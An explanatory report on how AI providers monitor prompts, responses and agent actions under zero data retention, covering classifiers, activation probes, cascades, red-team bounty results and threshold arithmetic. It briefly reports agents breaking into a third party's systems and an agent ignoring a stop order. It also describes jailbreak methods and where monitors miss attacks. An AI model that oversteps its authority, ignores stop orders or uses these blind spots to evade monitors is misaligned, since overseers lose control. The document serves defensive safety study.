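# Automated monitoring and zero data retention as safeguards for deployed AI systems

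## What the monitors watch and what zero data retention withholds

Automated monitoring of deployed AI systems uses software to find signs of harm in an AI product's traffic and respond to them. The traffic consists of the prompts people send, the responses a language model writes and the actions it takes. Companies that sell access to such models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use monitors to stop or trace people who misuse a model, and increasingly to catch a model that does more than it was asked to do. Many of their business customers handle health records, client files or trading plans that they are not allowed to leave stored with another company, so they ask for a contract that rules out such storage.

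Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses after it has processed a request, with stated exceptions. The provider's machines still process the full prompt and response during the request, and automated checks can run then.

The wording differs a little between companies. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff also cannot access the content for review. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, nothing is stored "at rest", meaning in lasting storage, after the response is returned. Mistral's *Zero data retention* limits the offer to "stateless" calls, which need no stored data once they are complete. In each case the agreement covers requests that a customer's own software sends through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Anthropic's consumer chat plans,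 for example, are not covered.

### One request, from prompt to log

A programmer at a bank might ask an AI agent to repair a failing test in the bank's payments software. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a command line or a web browser and basing its next step on the result.

The bank's software sends the provider the programmer's words together with the relevant code and the bank's standing instructions. The request is encrypted in transit, but it has to be decrypted at the other end because the model works on readable text. Another company may also handle the request. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI uses a service from the network firm Cloudflare so that requests to its US and European regional addresses are decrypted inside the chosen region. The bank, the provider's servers and perhaps a subcontractor's servers therefore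 have the content, but nobody at the provider is reading it as it comes in.

An input monitor examines the prompt. It is usually a classifier, a model that scores whether content belongs to a category, such as malware or help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Each looks for a specific type of violation, and several can run at once alongside the conversation. When one flags a prompt, the system can steer the response by adding instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing text that precedes the user's words), or in a narrow set of cases stop the response entirely. This is a real-time check because it happens early enough to prevent a harmful response.

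Some classifiers, which researchers also call probes, read a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes language) instead of text. OpenAI added probes to detect cyber abuse of GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company prepared its later model GPT-6 Astra for release. A probe needs access to the model's internals while it runs, so a customer who only rents the model cannot operate one.

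The model then writes its answer, and an output monitor scores that too. The answer contains information that the prompt lacked. For example, the model may respond to a vague question about a software flaw with general advice or with a working attack program.

In the bank's case, the model first responds with a tool call to run the test suite. Who has access to what follows depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's command-line, text-editor and computer-use tools run in the customer's environment, so Anthropic receives the command the model wrote and whatever output the bank's software sends back, but cannot see what happens on the bank's machine in between. When a tool fetches a web page, the page's publisher may log the address and other details of the request. If a third company provides the tool, that company's retention rules also apply.

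An action monitor examines what the agent does or is about to do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company runs one whenever Astra is used externally with the ability to call tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. The monitor's classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop the activity automatically. A user of ChatGPT, or of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, may then have to review the action before the work continues, but a task that came through the API stops. If nothing stops the action, the tool's result goes back to the provider as a new request and the checks begin again, perhaps dozens of times before the bank's test passes.

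The contract determines what remains afterwards. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. ZDR excludes the customer's content from those logs. Under its ZDR arrangements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so there can be a record that a request from the bank scored high for malware even where the request itself is gone. Both companies reserve exceptions to ZDR for legal duties and some flagged content. The bank may still log everything itself, because ZDR binds only the provider.

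Where logs with content exist, monitors can also analyse stored traffic. This is called offline review. Software or people do it after the event, too late to hold back a response but in time to close an account. Its great advantage is that it can compare many interactions. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. This can reveal an automated influence operation, whose posts may look harmless individually but not together. Analysis that links requests, sessions or accounts is called cross-request monitoring, and the retention window is the period for which the traffic remains available to it. Under ZDR, the input, output and action monitors keep working much as before, but the monitor on stored traffic has almost no data to analyse.

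### Four problems, and what one request gives away

How much that loss matters depends on the harm and on how much a single request contains. A stateless API stores nothing between calls, so the customer's software normally sends the conversation so far with every new call, and a monitor limited to one request may still have forty earlier turns to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence that use conversations in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the conversation as a whole can. A monitor can still detect such a case under ZDR, unless the user moves to a new session or a second account. Software that trims old turns to save space can also prevent detection.

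A single request reveals deliberate misuse when the user asks outright for something harmful, such as ransomware. It may not when the user splits the job into parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyber attack. Best-of-N jailbreaking falls between these two cases. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. In this variety, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes it, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Every variant is harmful, and a classifier may flag any of them. But if each has an independent 1% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A check that evaluates each request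 separately does not apply more scrutiny to the last variant than to the first. Retained classifier results help even under ZDR, since a long run of flags on one account is itself a suspicious pattern.

A stolen API key is harder to detect from any one request, because the key is valid and the thief may only want free use of the model. The theft is more likely to show as a departure from the account's usual activity, so Anthropic compares signs such as sudden spikes with typical usage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials among the reasons for monitoring traffic over time. However, some of that monitoring doesn't require access to what customers write. OpenAI's documentation classes usage statistics and billing information as system data, separate from customer content, and a provider with such figures could notice a tenfold jump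 in a ZDR account without reading any content. A thief who stayed within the account's normal volume would escape that test, and someone would then have to notice a change in subject matter to detect the theft.

A monitor that checks one request at a time is best suited to catching instructions planted in material an agent reads. For example, a web page or a stranger's e-mail might contain an order to send the contents of a folder to an outside address. OpenAI's system card calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The planted text and the user's actual request usually reach the model together, so a monitor can compare them. Astra itself also withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23%. Those attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI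 also uses in training, so an attacker with new methods might succeed more often.

An agent can exceed its authority without anyone misusing it. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to be solving a test of hacking skill broke into a third party's systems. A single request can reveal this kind of overreach if it states the limits of the job and shows an action that plainly breaks them, but often it does neither. For example, whether an agent at a bank may copy a customer file depends on its orders, which may exist only in the bank's internal rules. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. In a short task, the same request contains both the order and the disobedience, but in a long task with several agents, they may be many requests apart.

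### Counting the errors

Whatever a monitor reads, it will miss some harmful use and flag some harmless use. The invented counts below are for a monitor that examines 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 22 | 968 | 990 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The two it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags, 22 of 990, or 2.2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 8 of 30, or 27%.

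The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and a buyer who confuses them will be badly surprised. A rate of 2.2% sounds like a monitor that is rarely wrong, yet 22 of its 30 alarms are false. The base rate connects the two:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same monitor examines 100,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, it still catches 8 but also flags 2,222 harmless requests, and its precision falls to about 0.4%. Severe misuse is presumably rarer than 1% of traffic at a large provider, and Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so even a tiny false positive rate can interrupt many customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. *Path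 to Astra* gives no rate for these interruptions.

Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure on live traffic, because finding the two misses requires reviewing the 970 requests that raised no alarm, and under ZDR the provider no longer has them.

### What comparison requires

Some harms can be detected only by comparing requests, which requires storing them. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30 days' retention a condition of using its most capable models, arguing that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. Its published explanations give no figure for how much misuse separate checks miss. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and a real risk to its business, which suggests that it believed its own argument. OpenAI continued to offer ZDR,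 though it also says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Someone must therefore keep a record for as long as the comparison takes, but in the designs both companies presented in 2026, that can be the customer rather than the provider.

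## Building a filter for prompts and responses

Under zero data retention, a provider depends heavily on the quality of the filters that check each request. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of building one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, designed to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a rebuilt system that uses a small fraction of the computing power.

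### Writing the policy

Building a filter begins with a set of rules in ordinary language, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. One they published on chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical (the most tightly controlled category under the Chemical Weapons Convention), and help with getting around export controls or suppliers' checks. A much longer list describes what the filter should let through, such as the chemistry of baking, soap, fireworks and batteries. That list also includes ransomware and counterfeit money, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons.

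Including training examples generated from the list of permitted topics made the classifiers over 40% more robust against attacks. These examples probably help by allowing a lower threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Designers set the threshold so that the filter refuses few harmless requests. If a classifier gives high scores to questions about fireworks, they have to raise the threshold, and more weapons questions then fall below it.

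Plain-language rules are also quick to change. When a new danger appears, or the filter keeps blocking a harmless topic, the designers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter without waiting for people to label thousands of conversations.

### Generating the examples

Real requests for help with nerve agents are rare, and under ZDR a provider could not normally keep them for training. Sharma and colleagues instead had a language model write the training examples. They used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote and answered prompts for each category in the constitution, so each example's category was already known. Another model removed accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled as weapons advice would train the classifier to flag refusals as harmful.

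Software then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and by applying known types of jailbreak to them. This makes it harder for the classifier to rely on particular wordings. Adding more kinds of variation, adding more data and using a larger classifier all generally improved the result.

For additional harmless text, the team used material from outside contractors rather than customer conversations. A bank with a zero data retention agreement can therefore have this kind of filter on its traffic without contributing any data to the filter's training.

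More training data can also make a classifier worse. An automated system for inventing new attacks helped the early classifiers, but the team excluded its output from a later version because its "harmless" examples were too close to the forbidden categories. They blurred the distinction the classifier was supposed to learn.

### Training a classifier or giving a model the policy

Fine-tuning a model (training it further) to filter conversations can work better than the simpler approach of showing a general-purpose model the rules and asking whether a conversation breaks them. Sharma and colleagues tried the simpler approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first with instructions alone, then with step-by-step reasoning, and then with 32 worked examples. Classifiers they fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more attacks than any of these, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost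 less to run.

Fine-tuning worked best when it started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. A model already trained to avoid harm keeps the definition of harm from that training, so it may flag any discussion of explosives, for example, when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

OpenAI has released a tool that improves on the simpler approach. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two models, one large and one small, that OpenAI trained to apply whatever written policy they are given. The operator supplies the policy with the content, and the model reasons about both before it gives a label. If the operator changes the policy, the new version applies from the next request, without retraining. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* traces the design to an internal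 tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them once it understands the real risks better, which is faster with a model that reads the policy than with a classifier that has to be retrained.

Despite this flexibility, OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, where the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or where a well-explained label matters more than a fast one. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, published around the time of the release, reports that OpenAI said it had devoted up to 16% of computing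 power in recent launches to this kind of safety reasoning.

OpenAI's published scores for these models are hard to turn into an expected number of misses. On a set of moderation examples from 2022, both sizes reached an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with 90% precision and 77% recall has the same F1, about 83%, as one with 77% precision and 90% recall, but a buyer worried about weapons would much prefer the one with higher recall. On ToxicChat, a collection of abusive and ordinary conversations with chatbots, the small model scored 79.9% and the large one 79.3%, so the larger model did no better. A harder internal test required the models to apply several policies, and Maginative reports that the large model's accuracy on it was 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5.

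Unlike most of the filters described here, gpt-oss-safeguard is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. A company with a ZDR agreement could use it to check its own logs on its own machines, with its own rules, without sending the content to anyone.

### Checking a response as it streams

Most users expect to see the text as the model writes it, so Sharma and colleagues' output classifier produces a new score after every token instead of waiting for the complete response. The system stops the response as soon as a score passes the threshold.

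The classifier learns to predict, from the part written so far, whether the complete response will be harmful. For a response of T tokens, training tries to minimise

loss = λ × L + the sum of BCE(y, pₜ) for t = 1 to T

The label y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. Keeping some of L, in a proportion set by λ, helps prevent the classifier from fitting quirks in the examples too closely.

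When a response is streamed, a single high score can stop a harmless answer, and later text cannot reverse that decision. The training therefore uses the highest score so far instead of the current one. If it did this from the start, the filter would learn only from the highest-scoring token, and training could become unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the individual scores and shift gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

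The response classifier attaches a number to each token. This is less accurate than stating a verdict in words, as the prompt classifier does, but a classifier that states its verdict in words would have been harder to build into a live stream.

A classifier can also recognise a harmful response too late, after the user has seen part of it. To measure how often this happens, the team took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where the output classifier had blocked a response, they cut the text at the point where it would have stopped and had a language model judge what the user would already have seen. They found harmful information in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. During a separate test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. One apparent defeat of the whole system depended on that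 error, so tests of a filter need to cover the software around it as well.

### Deciding what a flag does

The 2025 system blocks any response to a flagged prompt and cuts off a flagged response. A milder option is to pause the response while a separate check runs. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a design that does this for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of OpenAI's 2026 models. Probes monitor each model as it generates text and trigger the pause if they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming.

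What happens after a flag affects how sensitive the filter can be. If every flag ends a conversation, very few can be false. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. A flag that only triggers a closer look perhaps delays the user by a moment, so its threshold can be far lower. The cheaper designs of 2026 depend on this lower threshold.

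### Reading the response together with the prompt

The 2025 output classifier processed only the response, which kept its running costs low. However, instructions to heat a mixture, filter it and dry the residue could come from a cookery lesson or a weapons recipe, and the prompt usually makes clear which. A prompt on its own can be just as ambiguous.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. It assesses the prompt first, then the response in small batches of tokens, taking into account everything that came before each batch. It stores its earlier calculations so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The existing prompt classifier already worked well on complete exchanges, so no special training was needed.

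To compare the designs, the team paid people to attack them (red-teaming). The attackers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts on the old pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

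The improvement made the filter about 50% more expensive, because a larger model now had to read the responses as well as the prompts.

### Cutting the cost

Cost had already been a problem for Sharma and colleagues, who estimated that their classifiers made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. In the conversations they sampled, prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and responses about 600, so much of the expense came from reading long prompts, nearly all of them harmless.

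A cascade saves compute by running the main classifier only on exchanges that a smaller one flags. In their first version, Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier about a third of the size of the main one and set its threshold low enough to flag the great majority of known attacks. It also flagged many harmless exchanges, but these went to the main classifier for a second check instead of being refused immediately. About 10% of traffic reached the main classifier. If checking everything with the main classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 for the small classifier plus 0.10 for the main one. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so to save much more, the designers had to replace it with something that uses almost none.

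They replaced it with a probe. A language model has to compute its activations anyway in order to write its answer, and a linear probe simply multiplies each of those numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

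Cunningham and colleagues made two adjustments to train the probe. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a brief spike would not get a harmless answer flagged. They also changed how much each token counts in training, because the training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons. The opening is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so an ordinary training method would push the probe's score for it towards 50%. They instead gave each token a weight proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score before conversion to a probability and τ is a constant. Tokens with low scores then count for very little, so the probe can score the innocent opening as harmless in both conversations. A high score during a harmless conversation gets a large weight and therefore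 a heavy penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone. Two text classifiers agreed more and gained less from being combined.

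In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The decision on that traffic is based on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The system uses about a fortieth of the computing power that the exchange classifier uses on its own.

OpenAI's monitor for biological risks is also a cascade, but its first stage only checks the topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content relates to biology. If it does, the content goes on to a second check that uses more compute. A small model can recognize biology much more easily than it can recognize an attempt to get past the safeguards, so the first stage should miss less. However, it would also send a student's homework on cell division to the second stage. The cascade saves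 much compute only when most traffic has nothing to do with biology, so it may save almost none for a pharmaceutical company.

OpenAI now applies this kind of safeguard to more than its most powerful models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes even Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as High in biological and chemical capability, the level at which OpenAI applies extra safeguards.

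Google DeepMind's cascade lets the probe decide more cases by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyber attacks. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a full language model. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange or refer it to the classifier, but it can't cause a refusal by itself. When DeepMind's probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty was large. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini in production.

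### What the red teams found

The filters in Anthropic's two papers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a subject, and are not guaranteed to block every harmful answer. Universal jailbreaks matter most because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and cannot tell a wrong one from a right one.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an invented process of 50 steps. With an unguarded model, the novice has a 95% chance of completing each step and about an 8% chance of completing all 50. For the guarded model, they assume that the novice gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise gets a partial one, which gives a 50% chance of completing the step. The chance per step falls only to 77%, but the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast. Real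 steps vary in difficulty, and a real novice could ask follow-up questions when something went wrong.

For the 2025 test, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, although nine reports met that standard for more than six questions. At full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports combined.

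However, the filter they attacked was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell. The figure usually quoted from the paper, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, is for a later filter that covered only chemical weapons and was tested by software, not human attackers. Together, that filter and Claude's own training stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds missing from the filter's training data, compared with 14% for Claude's training alone. The result is impressive, but automated tests, unlike paid attackers, don't adapt to how the filter responds.

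*Constitutional Classifiers++* closes most of this gap, because the same design went through both red-teaming and a trial on real traffic. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions. During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter's verdicts are recorded but do not affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

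| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk methods found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The costs in the table are relative to another filter, not to the cost of running the model. If the old pair added about 23.7% to that cost, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for their version, the final system would add less than 1%. This is only a rough estimate because the two versions used different models.

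The refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older figure represents 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Their own version of the old pair of classifiers refused 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs, so its main advantage is that it uses less compute.

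The evidence on security is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk methods, while attempts on the final system produced one. That is encouraging, but a difference of two or three could be partly luck. The team also changed the target questions and the payment scheme between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

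A bounty programme also reaches only the people who join it. None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also attacked versions of both the 2025 and 2026 systems. Its American counterpart, CAISI, and the research group FAR.AI attacked versions of the 2026 system. The success rates in the 2026 paper come from the bounty programme and leave out what these groups found.

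An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model's answers less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of a kind that could evade the old pair of filters and measured how well Claude Opus 4 could still answer difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap between these results suggests that some future attack could reduce accuracy less.

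### Strengths and weaknesses

These filters work best on a narrow subject with rules that people can write down, such as chemical weapons. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, and an international treaty already lists the chemicals. About 14% of a sample of attempts from the 2025 red-teaming succeeded against Claude's training alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the response classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

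OpenAI's results with biology look similar. Nerds Chalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* reports that a monitor for two of OpenAI's 2025 models blocked 98.7% of the risky biology prompts in its tests. Red teamers had spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations to help train the monitor. A score on test prompts is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would stop a determined user, who can rephrase a request after each refusal.

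Even in a well-defined subject, false alarms mostly affect experts. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons filter on harmless exam questions. It flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. The filter also blocked 3.4% of everyday conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. The system's 0.38% average would therefore understate the false alarms at a chemical company. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, so the problem seems to come partly from small models' limited knowledge of chemistry.

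Cyber security is harder because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A security team may need to know exactly how a flaw works to fix it. The table gives the rates Kramár and colleagues measured for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash working from a written instruction. They used research data, not live traffic.

| Prompts | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
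|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | | |
| Short attack requests | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Requests rewritten by an AI attacker | 57.5% | 79.4% |
| **Harmless** | | |
| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
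| Long conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The percentages are recall for harmful prompts and false positive rates for harmless ones. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, yet matches it on short attacks and raises about half as many false alarms on short security questions. It does worse on material that differs from its training data, and its recall falls to 57.5% when another model rewrites the requests. Both methods also flag harmless security work far more often than ordinary coding. Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted this when they chose their thresholds, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question. That may suit a provider with millions of programmers among its users, but a security firm would want the opposite weighting.

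A probe can fail on unfamiliar material, such as very long prompts, and a different design can help. The simplest probe averages its scores over the entire prompt. It caught 86% of short attacks but under 1% of those in very long prompts, because a request of a few dozen tokens hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands. Using the highest single score avoids that problem, but then a single high-scoring harmless token can cause a false alarm. One probe of this type caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

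The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, much as Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over 16 tokens. It was trained only on short conversations but still caught 97% of the long attacks. Training directly on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

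## Setting the threshold and measuring the errors

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also interrupts more harmless ones. A sensible setting depends on how rare harmful requests are and how serious each kind of error is, and providers have only rough estimates of both.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which comes to 100 a day. If its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 95 of the harmful requests and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. The monitor makes the right decision on 99.9% of requests, but its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 95 ÷ 10,095, or about 0.9%.

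The ratio of correct flags to false ones is easier to reason with than precision itself. With N requests, a base rate b, a recall r and a false positive rate f, the monitor raises N × b × r correct flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. In the ratio of the two, N cancels out:

correct flags ÷ false flags = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (r ÷ f)

In this example, r ÷ f is 950, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 950, but those odds started at about 1 to 100,000. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision only to 1%, while halving the false positive rate would almost double precision, to 1.9%.

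A second check helps far more. Suppose it examines only flagged requests and keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 95% |
| Cheap monitor, then second check | 85.5 on average | about 100 | 46% | 85.5% |

If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the cheap monitor alone would require about 105 reviewers working eight hours a day, and the cascade would require two. However, the cascade misses 14 or 15 harmful requests a day instead of 5.

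This calculation works only if the 90% and the 1% hold for the requests that reach the second check. If a vendor measured them on ordinary traffic, applying them to flagged traffic assumes independence, meaning that the second check is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless request that the first monitor wrongly flagged than any other harmless request. It probably is more likely to, because some harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, look harmful to most classifiers. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and precision would be 8% instead of 46%.

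Two monitors' errors are closer to independent when the monitors work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that their activation probe and their text classifier tended to make different mistakes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar arrangement in Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 5, where a probe checks every request and passes the ones it flags to a second stage. A buyer comparing such systems should ask for the second stage's error rates on the requests it receives from the probe.

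A monitor cannot correctly flag more harmful requests than there are, so its precision is at most the base rate divided by the share of traffic it flags. No provider knows its base rate exactly, so it must assume one to calculate this limit. Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system flagged 0.05% of queries in its trial on live traffic. If 1 in 100,000 queries in the trial was harmful, at most 2% of the flags were correct.

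### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Low precision does not prove that a threshold is wrong. Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, C_false the cost of flagging a harmless request and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

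If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the provider should flag any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should flag any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%.

The same ratio determines whether the second check is worth having. The table gives a weighted daily total of each design's errors in the example, counting a false alarm as 1 and a correct flag as 0.

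| Cost of one miss | Cheap monitor alone | With second check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,500 | 1,550 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 14,600 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 145,100 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the designs are almost equally good. The design that produces 10,000 false alarms a day is the better choice if that ratio is ten times higher, but not if it is ten times lower.

The rule also requires p to be a real probability, which a classifier's score often is not. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 only when half of all requests are harmful. In the example, 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, so the odds shrink to 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. That falls just short of the threshold for a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This correction assumes that the harmful requests in live traffic resemble those in the training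 data.

### Why people disagree about the costs

Anthropic set unusually low thresholds for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but has stricter safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

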